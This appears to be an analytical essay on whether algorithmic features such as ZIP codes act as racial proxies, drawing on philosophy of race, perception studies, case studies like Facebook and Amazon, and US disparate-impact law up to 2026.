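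This answers the objection that race can't be a cause if it is socially constructed. But it only gives a single effect of race if different ways of changing race have about the same result. For the bird, the shade of red or blue doesn't matter. In the lender's model, however, changing an applicant's looks or ancestry has no effect on the decision, while moving the applicant from West to East turns an acceptance into a refusal. To get one number for the effect of race, someone must decide how much weight to give each change.

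Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are partly moral, and *Bostock* shows that judges face them too. An employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom it would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed, which the causal test doesn't specify.

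Suppose an employer rejects a white man called Jamal because the employer thinks he is Black. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, argue that we have to explain this in the same way as the rejection of a Black applicant, so the victim's actual race can't be the best explanation in either case. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can accept much of this, since they cite scholars who think the wrong lies in responding to the social meanings of race, whoever the victim is.

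That position may also help explain the refusal of the 100 white applicants from East. It would be strange to say that the lender refused them for being Black. Mossé and colleagues distinguish the effects of belonging to a racial group from the effects of the social norms that make up the group. If the explanation is social norms, a white family can lose a loan because of how society treats a Black neighbourhood. But this is a claim about why the rule exists, which differs from the ordinary idea that a lender refused someone because of their race.

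### Courts and the making of racial categories

In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, Gamal reaches a similar conclusion from legal history. Judges had asked about Bhagat Singh Thind's caste, blood and birthplace, but the Supreme Court cited common knowledge in ruling that Indians were distinguishable from white people. Gamal argues that judges used such facts to draw a racial category and then presented it as something everybody already knew.

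Gamal thinks modern courts are no clearer about which traits stand for race. In *Rice v. Cayetano*, Harold Rice, a white man born in Hawai'i, challenged a rule that only descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778 could elect the trustees of an agency that managed resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. The state argued that the rule was not racial because the islands' early inhabitants may have come from several places, and because the rule excluded a person of purely Polynesian descent with no ancestors there in 1778 but included a largely white person with one such ancestor. The Supreme Court still held that ancestry was a proxy for race, and said that a class defined by ancestry can be racial without including every member of a race.

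After the Civil War, Congress passed laws to help "freedmen", people who had been enslaved. In the 2023 admissions case, Justice Clarence Thomas considered these laws race-neutral because not all Black people in the United States had been slaves. Gamal adds that courts have declined to treat some hairstyles closely associated with Black people as proxies for race.

Purpose may explain some of this, since the Court in *Rice* relied on what it saw as the rule's racial purpose as well as its operation. But Thomas's argument was about overlap, and by that standard the Hawaiian rule should have been race-neutral too. Gamal mainly objects that judges treat such choices as self-evident and rarely defend them, and that developers now do the same when they remove ZIP codes but keep equally revealing features.

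Gamal also objects to statistical methods, such as Yang and Dobbie's correction, that try to remove the effect of race from other variables. These methods need data on each person's race. But officials have long used ancestry, birthplace and similar facts to decide which race to record, so Gamal finds it paradoxical to treat race as separate from those facts.

How serious this problem is depends on how the race column was filled in. Suppose a clerk had entered "Black" for everyone in East and "white" for everyone in West. Race and district would then be the same variable, and no regression could divide the risk of default between them. Imputed race comes close to this case because it depends partly on address. If applicants state their own race, the two variables can differ, and the calculation works. It then removes from the model the information that district gives about applicants' answers.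 A thick constructivist would say that this leaves much of race in the model, since the answers are only labels for a social position.

In Gamal's view, judging algorithms by their results doesn't avoid the issue either. Someone still has to decide how large a racial gap is acceptable, and a developer who attributes part of the gap to natural differences between races builds a false theory of race into the system.

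Gamal's most novel claim is that developers are creating new classes of people. Companies can group users by what they do online and then give each group different access to housing, credit and jobs. Gamal criticises a settlement between the Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook, for using such a narrow idea of a racial proxy that Meta can keep forming these groups. Gamal regards this grouping as a kind of racialisation, the process by which societies make races.

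The comparison is useful as a warning, since a group that doesn't appear in any census could still be shut out of loans for years. It is less clear that such a group would be a race, because its members may not know they belong to it and strangers can't recognise them. Under Hu's definition, people are assigned a racial position because of how they look, so a group formed from browsing habits would not qualify. Gamal acknowledges that the consequences of these groupings are still unknown.

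### Whether any variable is neutral

The main objection to constructivism is that it counts too much as acting on race. Income, schooling, savings, arrests and missed payments all correlate with race in the United States. If all of them are part of race, a lender that refuses people who have missed payments acts on race, and so does one that refuses people from East. Every lender would then be guilty of acting on race, and the accusation would no longer distinguish one lender from another.

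Hu's definition excludes correlates that don't make up a social position. The gene variant behind sickle-cell disease correlates with race, but carrying it isn't a social position, so a doctor who tests for it isn't necessarily acting on race. The flood-prone district where Ghanaian and Nigerian nurses settled is a harder case, but living there is arguably not part of what it means to be Black in America.

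This limit excludes few of the features that lenders, employers and courts use, since thick theories of race include wealth, education, work and contact with the police. Mossé and colleagues consider a related worry, that people could change race by moving house or choosing a different college. They reply that race depends on many features together, so changing one need not change a person's race. This is a sensible answer about people, but it makes the problem with algorithms harder. If no single feature settles someone's race, we need to know how many a model can use before it is acting on race, and the theory doesn't specify this.

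If poverty is part of being Black, it can't also be an effect of being Black, just as being crimson can't cause something to be red. This is another problem, because people want to be able to say that racism makes Black families poorer. In their discussion of hiring, Mossé and colleagues suggest that a person's current social position can be part of their race and still cause the position they occupy later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper disagreement over whether race could exist without a racial hierarchy. If it could not, closing every gap would abolish races rather than make them equal.

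The better reply is that acting on race is not always wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave it to a theory of fair treatment to decide when it is wrong, so a constructivist can say that missed payments are bound up with race and still allow a lender to use them. The accusation then applies only to lenders that treat people differently when they ought to treat them alike, which gives it content again. This limit is usable if someone states and defends the standard for fair treatment. But that standard comes from a view about justice, so two people who agree completely about what race is could still disagree about whether the lender may refuse East.

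American law makes this reply risky, because courts are suspicious of benign uses of race too. If living in East is part of being Black, a university that favours applicants from East is using race as well. In *Rice*, the Court treated ancestry and race as closely enough related to strike down a rule meant to protect Indigenous Hawaiians. A constructivist who persuades courts about what race is, but not about what fairness requires, could make such programmes harder to defend.

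One way to avoid this is to stop trying to fit every case into the two existing legal categories. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* that some algorithmic discrimination is best understood as a third form. The lender's refusals could then be discriminatory even if the district is not part of race. Lawmakers would still have to decide what justification to require for the third form, which is the question Hellman raises about normative proxies.

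## How people read scores and categories as race

Most people who see a score have no theory of what race is. A loan officer sees that the model has rated an applicant from East as risky. The applicant gets a refusal, a reporter compares refusals across neighbourhoods, and a researcher looks for a data column that can stand in for race. Any of them may treat the score or the district as racial, even if the lender's developers did not intend this.

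### Rose's race function

In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose 2022), the economist Evan Rose models perceived race as a function r(X), where X is everything an observer knows about a person. The function ranges from 0, for someone the observer sees as most clearly white, to 1, for someone seen as most clearly Black. Rose's example is a judge deciding on bail, who sees a defendant's skin colour, hair and clothes, reads the criminal record and listens to the lawyer. Judges can differ in how they turn these facts into a race, and one judge can do it differently on different days.

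The judge then picks the action a, such as release or detention, that has the highest value to them:

U(a, r(X), X)

X appears twice in this formula. A prison record may count against a defendant because the judge expects people with records to miss their court dates. The record may also make the judge see the defendant as more Black and treat the defendant worse for that reason. Rose calls only the second effect discrimination, whether it comes from dislike of Black people or from beliefs about them as a group.

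Suppose a record moves a defendant from 0.5 to 0.6 on the judge's scale, and the judge is 20 percentage points more likely to detain someone at 1 than someone at 0. If the record also adds 10 points for reasons unrelated to race, its total effect is 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 points. A researcher who has only the records and the decisions can't distinguish this judge from one who ignores race and adds 12 points for a record.

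Rose suggests two solutions. One is to find something that changes perceived race but has no legitimate bearing on the decision. Skin colour is the clearest candidate, but researchers can rarely change it without changing anything else. The other is to compare people who differ in perceived race but whose traits, taken together, ought to lead to the same decision. Both require the researcher to take a position on what ought to affect the decision.

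The model is also a reason to be careful with statistical adjustment. Rose compares Emily and Latisha, who both graduated from Harvard with top honours in mathematics. An employer may see a smaller racial difference between them than between an average Emily and an average Latisha. If a pay gap disappears when a researcher compares only people with similar education, that may mean employers don't discriminate, or that the researcher has selected people whom employers hardly see as racially different.

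Rose used survey data on Americans in their late twenties and early thirties that included recordings of their speech. Controlling for education, region and test scores greatly reduced the wage gap between Black and white workers, but it also reduced the difference between the two groups in how often listeners thought they were Black. Rose estimates that the apparent reduction in the wage gap would be 40% smaller if speech is what matters for perceived race.

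People who use a program's scores perceive race, even though the program does not. Rose lists an algorithm's recommendation among the factors that might sway a bail judge. If the judge associates high risk with Black defendants, a high score could also raise r(X), and the judge would be reading the score partly as a sign of race. It is a guess that scores have this effect, but researchers have tested similar effects with clothing, names and prison records.

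### Clothes, names and neighbourhoods

In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) dressed computer-generated faces in either a business suit or a janitor's uniform. They used 16 faces, each in 13 versions ranging from typically white to typically Black, and asked 34 students to label each one "White" or "Black" as fast as they could. For a face in the middle of the range, the janitor's uniform raised the odds of a "Black" label by about 20%. Students called the most ambiguous faces Black 60–70% of the time, so the clothes changed that rate by roughly four percentage points. The effect was smaller for faces whose race was clearer.

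In a second experiment, 21 students answered by moving a computer mouse to one of two boxes. When they labelled a face in a janitor's uniform "White", the mouse tended to drift towards the "Black" box on the way, and a suit had the opposite effect on faces they labelled "Black". Freeman and colleagues conclude that stereotypes about status influence the perception of race even when they don't change the answer.

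The samples were small and mostly white, and the effects barely reached statistical significance. Freeman and colleagues also point out that the students may have responded to something other than status, such as stereotypes about intelligence or about who does dirty work. Still, the researchers chose the clothes at random, so the result can't be due to real differences between the people shown.

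Names have a much larger effect. Rose reports research by Gaddis on names that Black mothers often choose, including Bria and Tamika. Birth records show that about 80% of girls with each name are Black. But close to 90% of people in Gaddis's survey associated Tamika with being Black, and fewer than 30% did so for Bria. Mothers of Brias are nearly four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have some college education. The respondents seem to have been reacting to social class as well as race.

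A program that estimates race from birth records would treat the two names alike, but an employer might not. A feature's accuracy in predicting recorded race can therefore be a poor guide to whether people will see it as racial.

Places can have racial associations too. Freeman and colleagues cite evidence that just mentioning the "inner city" can bring race to mind in a policy debate. The lender's file lists only "East", but a local newspaper's readers would know the area's racial makeup.

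### Prison, poverty and recorded race

A prison record might also change how other people classify someone's race. The best-known evidence comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979. For many years its interviewers recorded whether they thought each person was white, Black or "other". Saperstein and Penner, in *The Race of a Criminal Record*, reported that people who had been to prison were more likely to be seen as Black, and to call themselves Black, regardless of how they had been classified before. The two sociologists later found similar patterns for unemployment and poverty.

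Critics replied that ordinary mistakes in the data could produce the same result. Gullickson's *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* explains how with a simulation of 10,000 people, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in a disadvantaged group D. Unemployment is 10% in A and 20% in D, and nobody changes group. The simulation then records the wrong group for a random 1% of people in each of two surveys.

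Because A is so large, most people who seem to move from D to A were always in A but were misrecorded in the first survey. Their unemployment rate is therefore only 10.8%, against 20% for people who stay in D. People who seem to move from A to D have a rate of 10.9%, slightly higher than the 10% among people who stay in A. Unemployment has no effect on whether people are in D, but these differences make it look as if losing a job moves people into D and having one moves them out. In a regression that controls for the earlier classification, unemployment appears to raise the odds of being in D by about half.

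This bias disappears when researchers compare each person only with themselves at other times. Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, did this for the 620 people in the survey who were ever interviewed in prison or jail. Interviewers classified 61 of them as white less often during those years than before, and another 61 more often. Hannon and DeFina conclude that interviewing someone in prison or jail doesn't make an interviewer more likely to see that person as Black.

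Saperstein and Penner (2016), in *Still Searching for a True Race?*, answered a related critique that Hannon and DeFina wrote with Kramer. They removed one-off changes, in which a person's classification switched for one survey and then switched back, and got similar results. They also ran their own simulation, which added random errors to both the earlier and the later record of race. For long-term unemployment, the effects on the log odds of each classification were:

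| | In the survey | From random error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Calls self Black | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Calls self white | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| Interviewer sees as Black | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Interviewer sees as white | −0.29 | −0.26 |

Saperstein and Penner take these simulations as evidence that error does not fully explain the effect. That is convincing for how people describe themselves, but random error accounts for nearly all of the effect on how interviewers see them. The paper's comparisons within individuals show a similar split. The effect of prison on calling oneself white fell by nearly half but remained statistically significant, while the effect on being seen as white by an interviewer fell by about four-fifths and was no longer significant.

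Most changes involved people who reported Hispanic origins. Interviewers changed their classification at least once for 87% of this group, but for only 8% of everyone else. The form had no Hispanic category, so interviewers had to choose between "white" and "other".

Saperstein and Penner's deeper objection to talk of errors is that race, unlike height, has no true value for a measurement to miss. On this view, an interviewer who writes "other" one year and "white" the next hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Gullickson agrees, and would count as error only a failure to record what someone meant to answer. But the simulation requires only that kind of error, in 1% of records.

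Noymer, Penner and Saperstein (2011), in *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates*, compared the race recorded on 22,905 death certificates with the race later reported by relatives or others who knew the deceased. The two disagreed in 1.1% of cases. For people whose race was reported the same way, the odds that officials had recorded them as Black were 2.4 times as high for homicide victims as for those who died of other causes, and 4.4 times as high after further adjustments. Noymer and colleagues think stereotypes about who gets murdered influenced the people who filled in the forms.

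That may be right, but random mistakes in the relatives' answers would also create such a pattern, for the reason Gullickson gives. Researchers can't check this by comparing repeated records for the same person, because each death is recorded only once. The numbers are also small. By the paper's estimate, families would have given a different classification to 204 of the 12,937 homicide victims whom officials recorded as Black in 1993.

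The evidence that status changes perceived race is strongest in the clothing experiments, where the effect is modest and appears mostly with ambiguous faces. It doesn't suggest that a bad credit score would make people see a typical white borrower as Black. But recorded race is less reliable than an auditor might hope. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, found that the label in justice agencies' files differed from a composite measure for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates. Most of the mismatches involved people listed in census data as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native American.

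### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories

People can also read a category as racial without classifying any individual. Between 2016 and 2020, Facebook let advertisers in the United States choose audiences by "ethnic affinity". The options were African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. *What Personalisation Can Do for You!* (Phan and Wark, 2021) describes how a machine-learning system assigned users to these groups based on what they liked, whom they interacted with and how they used the site. Facebook did not ask users their race.

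Facebook denied that the categories were racial and told advertisers that its system was "based on affinity, not ethnicity". A spokesperson told Ars Technica that a user in the African American group was someone who liked African American content, and that the company could not say whether that person was Black. Facebook also presented the categories as a way to include communities that advertisers had neglected.

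Many readers concluded that Facebook was sorting people by race. In October 2016 ProPublica bought a housing ad that excluded people in these groups, and reported that Facebook let advertisers "exclude users by race". Years of criticism and lawsuits followed. Facebook removed the categories in August 2020 and said it was simplifying its advertising tools.

Facebook's description was probably accurate but incomplete. A white fan of Black musicians could have landed in the African American group, and a Black user with other interests could have been left out. But the company had named the groups after census categories, so an advertiser who wanted to keep Black tenants away could select a labeled proxy without having to find one. If Facebook had called the same group "Cluster 41", excluding it would have affected the same users, but few advertisers would have known how to misuse it and few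 reporters would have noticed. Denmark's official "non-Western" category has led to a similar dispute over whether a label that doesn't mention race is racial.

Phan and Wark argue that a platform can personalise what it shows someone only by grouping that person with similar people, so personalisation requires discrimination. Race then returns as a pattern of likeness between users, even after the company deletes the categories. This explains well why removing three labels changed little about what the system could infer. It is less convincing as a claim about racial discrimination, because it uses "discrimination" in two senses. Grouping people who like yoga discriminates in the sense of telling people apart, but whether it treats anyone worse by race depends on who ends up in the group and what they are refused.

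### Amazon's delivery map

In April 2016 Bloomberg reporters compared census data with the area covered by Amazon's same-day delivery service, which had no racial label. In six large cities, the service left out ZIP codes where most residents were Black. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered it. In Boston the company delivered to the neighbourhoods around Roxbury, a historically Black area, but not to Roxbury.

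Amazon said that demographics played no role. It had looked for ZIP codes with many Prime members and considered their distance from its warehouses. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that they had no evidence that the company chose areas by race, but they still presented the map as a racial pattern and compared it with the history of segregation in the same cities. Politicians in Boston, New York and Chicago objected. Within two weeks, Amazon had promised to extend same-day delivery to Roxbury, the Bronx and the South Side of Chicago.

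Low membership could explain a gap in the middle of a served area more easily than distance could. If fewer people in Roxbury subscribed, the rule would have excluded it without using any information about race. People there may have subscribed less because they had less money, and Amazon's leaving them out gave them another reason not to join. The case resembles the lender's refusal of East, except that residents of Roxbury could see the result on a map. Amazon could fix the pattern without admitting any racial purpose, because its critics had mostly not alleged one.

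### Skin tone in tests of face analysis

Other researchers, as well as the press, read the skin-tone categories in *Gender Shades* as race. In this 2018 paper, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They sorted the faces by skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types and to judge the risk of skin cancer. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

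Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately avoided racial categories. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, quote their reasons: racial labels are "unstable", skin type is visually more precise, and default camera settings favour lighter skin. The New York Times nevertheless reported the results under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", which replaced skin type with race and gender classification with facial recognition. A 2020 paper by Yang and others, also quoted in the review, used skin colour as a "surrogate for race membership", citing earlier work. Abdu and colleagues also list skin tone among the racial classification schemes they found.

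Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, stays closer to what the test measured and connects its error rates to male privilege and colourism (worse treatment of people with darker skin, including within one racial group). The difference between skin type and race matters because a company could make its program work equally well for every skin type and still leave a gap between racial groups if the program also has trouble with other facial features. A comparison of Black and white users could also hide poor results for the darkest-skinned people by averaging them with everyone else's. Reading the results as race still did some good in this case, because all three companies soon released versions that made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women.

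Skin-tone scales still depend on human judgement. Survey researchers have found that white raters using one common scale mark Black people as darker than Black raters do. Rose describes how Time magazine darkened O.J. Simpson's police photograph for its cover. The man who produced the image denied any racial motive and compared the darkening to dimming the lights for a sombre scene on stage. Rose cites the cover as an example of stigma changing how an individual's race appears, and the man's explanation, even if sincere, doesn't affect that point.

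### How fairness researchers choose categories

Researchers who test algorithms for racial bias have to decide what counts as race before they can start. Abdu and colleagues looked at how they did so in 60 papers that appeared between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Of these, 24 never defined racial categories and 12 left them abstract, to be filled in by whoever used the method. The other 24 used 14 different schemes:

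| Scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemes. No paper used the exact US census categories, and only three explained what they did with multiracial people.

These choices can change the result of an audit. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of 200 Black applicants, 20% of 100 Hispanic applicants, 5% of 100 Asian applicants and 10% of 600 white applicants. The gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants is 20 percentage points. If the auditor instead compares white applicants with everyone else, the gap is about 11 points, because the lower refusal rates for Hispanic and Asian applicants bring down the non-white average.

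Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for their choice of categories. Some used whatever categories a city office had recorded. Others chose groups large enough for reliable statistics, or used two groups because their algorithm could handle only two. One paper used "the first binary feature" because its data contained no sensitive attribute. That is a reasonable way to check that a program runs, but a reader who saw only the resulting chart could easily mistake it for a finding about a disadvantaged group.

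Abdu and colleagues argue that such decisions are political and that the field's habits make them hard to see. One person coded the papers, and the sample comes from the conference's first three years, so the numbers may not describe current practice. They accept that different questions can call for different categories. Comparing Black and white borrowers, for example, makes sense in a study of redlining. But they object that most papers did not explain why their categories suited their question.

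### How much intent matters to observers

In the cases of Facebook and Amazon, a denial of racial purpose did not stop people from reading a system as racial. It might still have made them less angry. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested this in a series of experiments. In the main one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection gave them lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm had. They then answered questions on scales from 0 to 100:

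| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 73 | 61 |
| Motivated by prejudice | 75 | 59 |
| Intended not to hire women | 75 | 54 |

Outrage was about a sixth lower when an algorithm was responsible, and the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole reduction. When Bigman and colleagues included perceived prejudice and perceived intention in the same analysis, both contributed, but prejudice contributed about two and a half times as much. People seem to care more about whether someone dislikes the group than about whether the outcome was planned. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers measured these beliefs but did not vary them.

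The main experiments concerned gender, but two smaller ones described racial discrimination. In those two, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, by 0.80 standard deviations in a sample of 122 and 0.39 in a sample of 240. The effect was smaller, at 0.26, among 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, who read about gender. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated, and gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

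Intent matters to observers, but most of their outrage remains when the culprit is an algorithm, at an average of 61 out of 100. In a separate experiment with 230 people, participants rated their agreement that the algorithm had discriminated at 80, against 89 for the human. This drop is smaller than the drops for outrage and prejudice, which suggests that people are more willing to excuse an algorithm than to deny that it discriminates.

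These results don't fully show whether people see discrimination regardless of intent. Participants rated the algorithm's intention at 54, so many of them apparently thought it had one. The story in the main experiment also told them that an audit had found the reason for the company's "gender discrimination". In real disputes, people usually have to decide for themselves whether a gap is discrimination. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same refusal rates, leave out the word "discrimination", and vary only what the developers knew and wanted.

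People who are refused may react differently from bystanders. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people considered an unfavourable decision about themselves fairer when it came from AI than when it came from a human. The decisions in that study might or might not have been due to discrimination, and refused applicants usually can't tell whether theirs were. This may be one reason racial patterns in scores reach the public more often through reporters with data than through individual complaints.

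In an experiment with 604 people, Kim, Lee and Oh (*Questioning Artificial Intelligence*) also found that white participants and people of colour judged an algorithm's racially biased results differently. Earlier evidence conflicts on how members of protected groups respond to discriminatory algorithms, according to Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti (*Like Human, Like Algorithm*, 2026). An average across all observers may therefore be a poor guide to how the people most affected by a system respond to it.

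In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) explained to some of their 716 participants that hiring algorithms learn from past human decisions. The explanation made no detectable difference to participants' views, so not knowing where the bias comes from is probably not why people go easier on algorithms.

Watson-Daniels would say that looking for a culprit is part of the problem. The argument draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of colour-blind racism, a set of ideas that make racial inequality look natural or unrelated to race. These ideas also reduce racism to the acts of people who mean harm. Someone who thinks this way will look at a lender's refusals, find no racist and look no further, even if the refusals continue a pattern that redlining began.

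This warning about where an inquiry should end is fair, but observers who ask about intent may be trying to decide whom to blame. That is a separate question from whether a pattern needs correcting. Amazon's critics could demand delivery in Roxbury without establishing what its planners intended. But if the planners had drawn the map to avoid Black customers, extending the service would not have been enough.

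## What the law asks about intent

American law also allows for correction without blame, because a claim of disparate impact, unlike a claim of disparate treatment, does not depend on what someone intended. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to eliminate disparate-impact claims, which would make most disputes over proxies depend on intent.

### The veterans' preference

The leading case on intent is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, from 1979. Massachusetts gave veterans who passed a civil-service exam priority over everyone else who passed, regardless of score. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, scored high enough in 1973 to come third on the list for one job, but the preference put her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores.

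The Supreme Court upheld the preference for veterans. The legislators must have known that nearly everyone it helped was a man, but the Court held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than knowledge. Legislators must have chosen the policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. The Court accepted that inevitable harm can be evidence of intent, but thought the wish to reward veterans explained this law well enough. Two dissenting justices would have made the state prove that sex had played no part.

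Officials seldom admit to a racial purpose, so courts infer it from circumstances. Under a 1977 ruling, *Arlington Heights*, they look at how unequal the effects are, the history behind the decision, any departure from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time. This works well for councils and school boards, which leave minutes and speeches. But when a lender's model-training software selects district from hundreds of features, the effects may be the only evidence.

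### What disparate impact asks instead

The Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination by public bodies, so disparate-impact claims must rest on statutes. In credit, the old test had three steps. The applicant first showed that a practice disproportionately burdened a protected group. The lender could then respond that the practice met a legitimate business need. The applicant could still win by showing that another practice would meet that need equally well with less disparity.

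Under disparate impact law, a challenger doesn't have to prove intent, but the law doesn't forbid every racial gap. Suppose someone challenges the lender that refuses 83% of Black applicants and 16% of white ones. The lender replies that people in the East district default more often. The challenger proposes refusing people who have missed two payments instead, which would turn away 10% of each group. If missed payments predict default as well as the district does, the lender loses, whatever its reason for choosing the district. If they predict default much less well, the lender may win, and all 300 Black applicants from East would still be refused.

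### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. In a July memorandum to organisations that receive federal money, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned that a neutral criterion is unlawful if someone designs or applies it to favour or disfavour people by race. One example was recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up. This approach reduces the legal risk for a lender that unintentionally excludes a mostly Black district, and increases it for a university that recruits there because of its racial make-up.

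The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote both ideas into its credit rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. The rule states that the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Comment 6(a)-2, which used to explain that test, is now titled "Disparate treatment". It states that the Act does not prohibit practices that are neutral on their face, "except to the extent that facially neutral criteria function as proxies for protected characteristics". The Act prohibits such proxies only if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics. This closely follows Bondi's wording.

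The CFPB bases its reading on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, a phrase about results. The credit law forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and has no such phrase. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts could look at the effects of lenders' practices and cited *Griggs*, but the CFPB gives the committee's statement less weight than the credit law's wording.

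One weakness in the CFPB's argument is that the 2015 ruling also covered a section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans and other property transactions, which has no phrase about results either. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this part of its ruling, and that an exemption for appraisers in the same section makes sense only if the section covers disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that *Griggs* used the words "on the basis of". Courts don't have to defer to the CFPB on this question. Before the rule, two federal appeals courts had allowed disparate-impact claims under the credit statute, and two had assumed without deciding that the statute allowed them.

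Some commenters on the draft warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that lenders still may not use proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability could discourage the use of AI to expand credit. This reply covers a lender that hides a racial aim behind a neutral feature, but it doesn't help an applicant whose lender let a training program find the district, because nobody designed or applied that feature with the intention the comment requires.

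Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm they could keep using imputed race to check their models. The bureau declined to amend the rule, saying the guidance they wanted was too detailed for a regulation. It also refused to say whether statistics alone could support a claim of disparate treatment, and left that to the courts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit law against some lenders, followed on August 7, 2026. In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, it promised to stop bringing disparate-impact cases of any kind but will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. It also criticized BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, as one of the "dodgy statistical methodologies" that disparate-impact cases encourage.

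American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, and only Congress can remove it. Private plaintiffs can still sue under it, as job applicants have sued the software company Workday. But in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion on whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. The FTC quotes the opinion's reasoning that the government may not coerce employers into decisions "motivated by race".

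### The states and the lawsuits

On September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, published the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite civil rights laws. They defend it both as a way to "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination" and as a remedy for unconscious prejudice and needless barriers. According to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith 2026), the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. The states can enforce disparate-impact liability under their own laws, as Massachusetts did in a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

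Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB ignored important comments and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. According to the NCLC, the suit did not ask for temporary relief, so the rule took effect on schedule. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The NCLC is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs in the second suit.

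Lenders, by contrast, are challenging a disparate-impact rule in court. In September the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own rule, which is separate from the fourteen states' action. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero 2026) reports the association's argument that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A lender in New Jersey could therefore be sued for leaving a racial gap alone or for how it closed the gap.

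### Philadelphia's six ZIP codes

In February 2026, the Third Circuit's decision in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia* made it clearer how courts treat a deliberately chosen proxy. The Third Circuit is the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The case concerned four selective public high schools that had mostly chosen their own students, using grades, attendance and, at some schools, interviews, recommendations or writing samples.

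In October 2021, the day before applications opened, the school district announced a central admissions system. To qualify, students needed A and B grades, 95% attendance and a high enough score on a computer-marked essay. The schools dropped interviews and recommendations. Qualifying students who lived in six ZIP codes got in automatically, and the rest entered a lottery for the remaining places. An expert on automated marking told the city council that the program judged the quality of the writing but not its content. The expert knew of no research showing that the pass marks predicted success at the schools.

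Three parents sued. Their children had qualified but lived outside the six ZIP codes and did not get into their first-choice schools. In five of the ZIP codes, Black and Hispanic residents made up between 65% and 95% of the population. In the sixth, white residents were the largest group, at 45%. Asian residents made up no more than 5.7% of the population in any of the six, compared with 10% in the school district as a whole.

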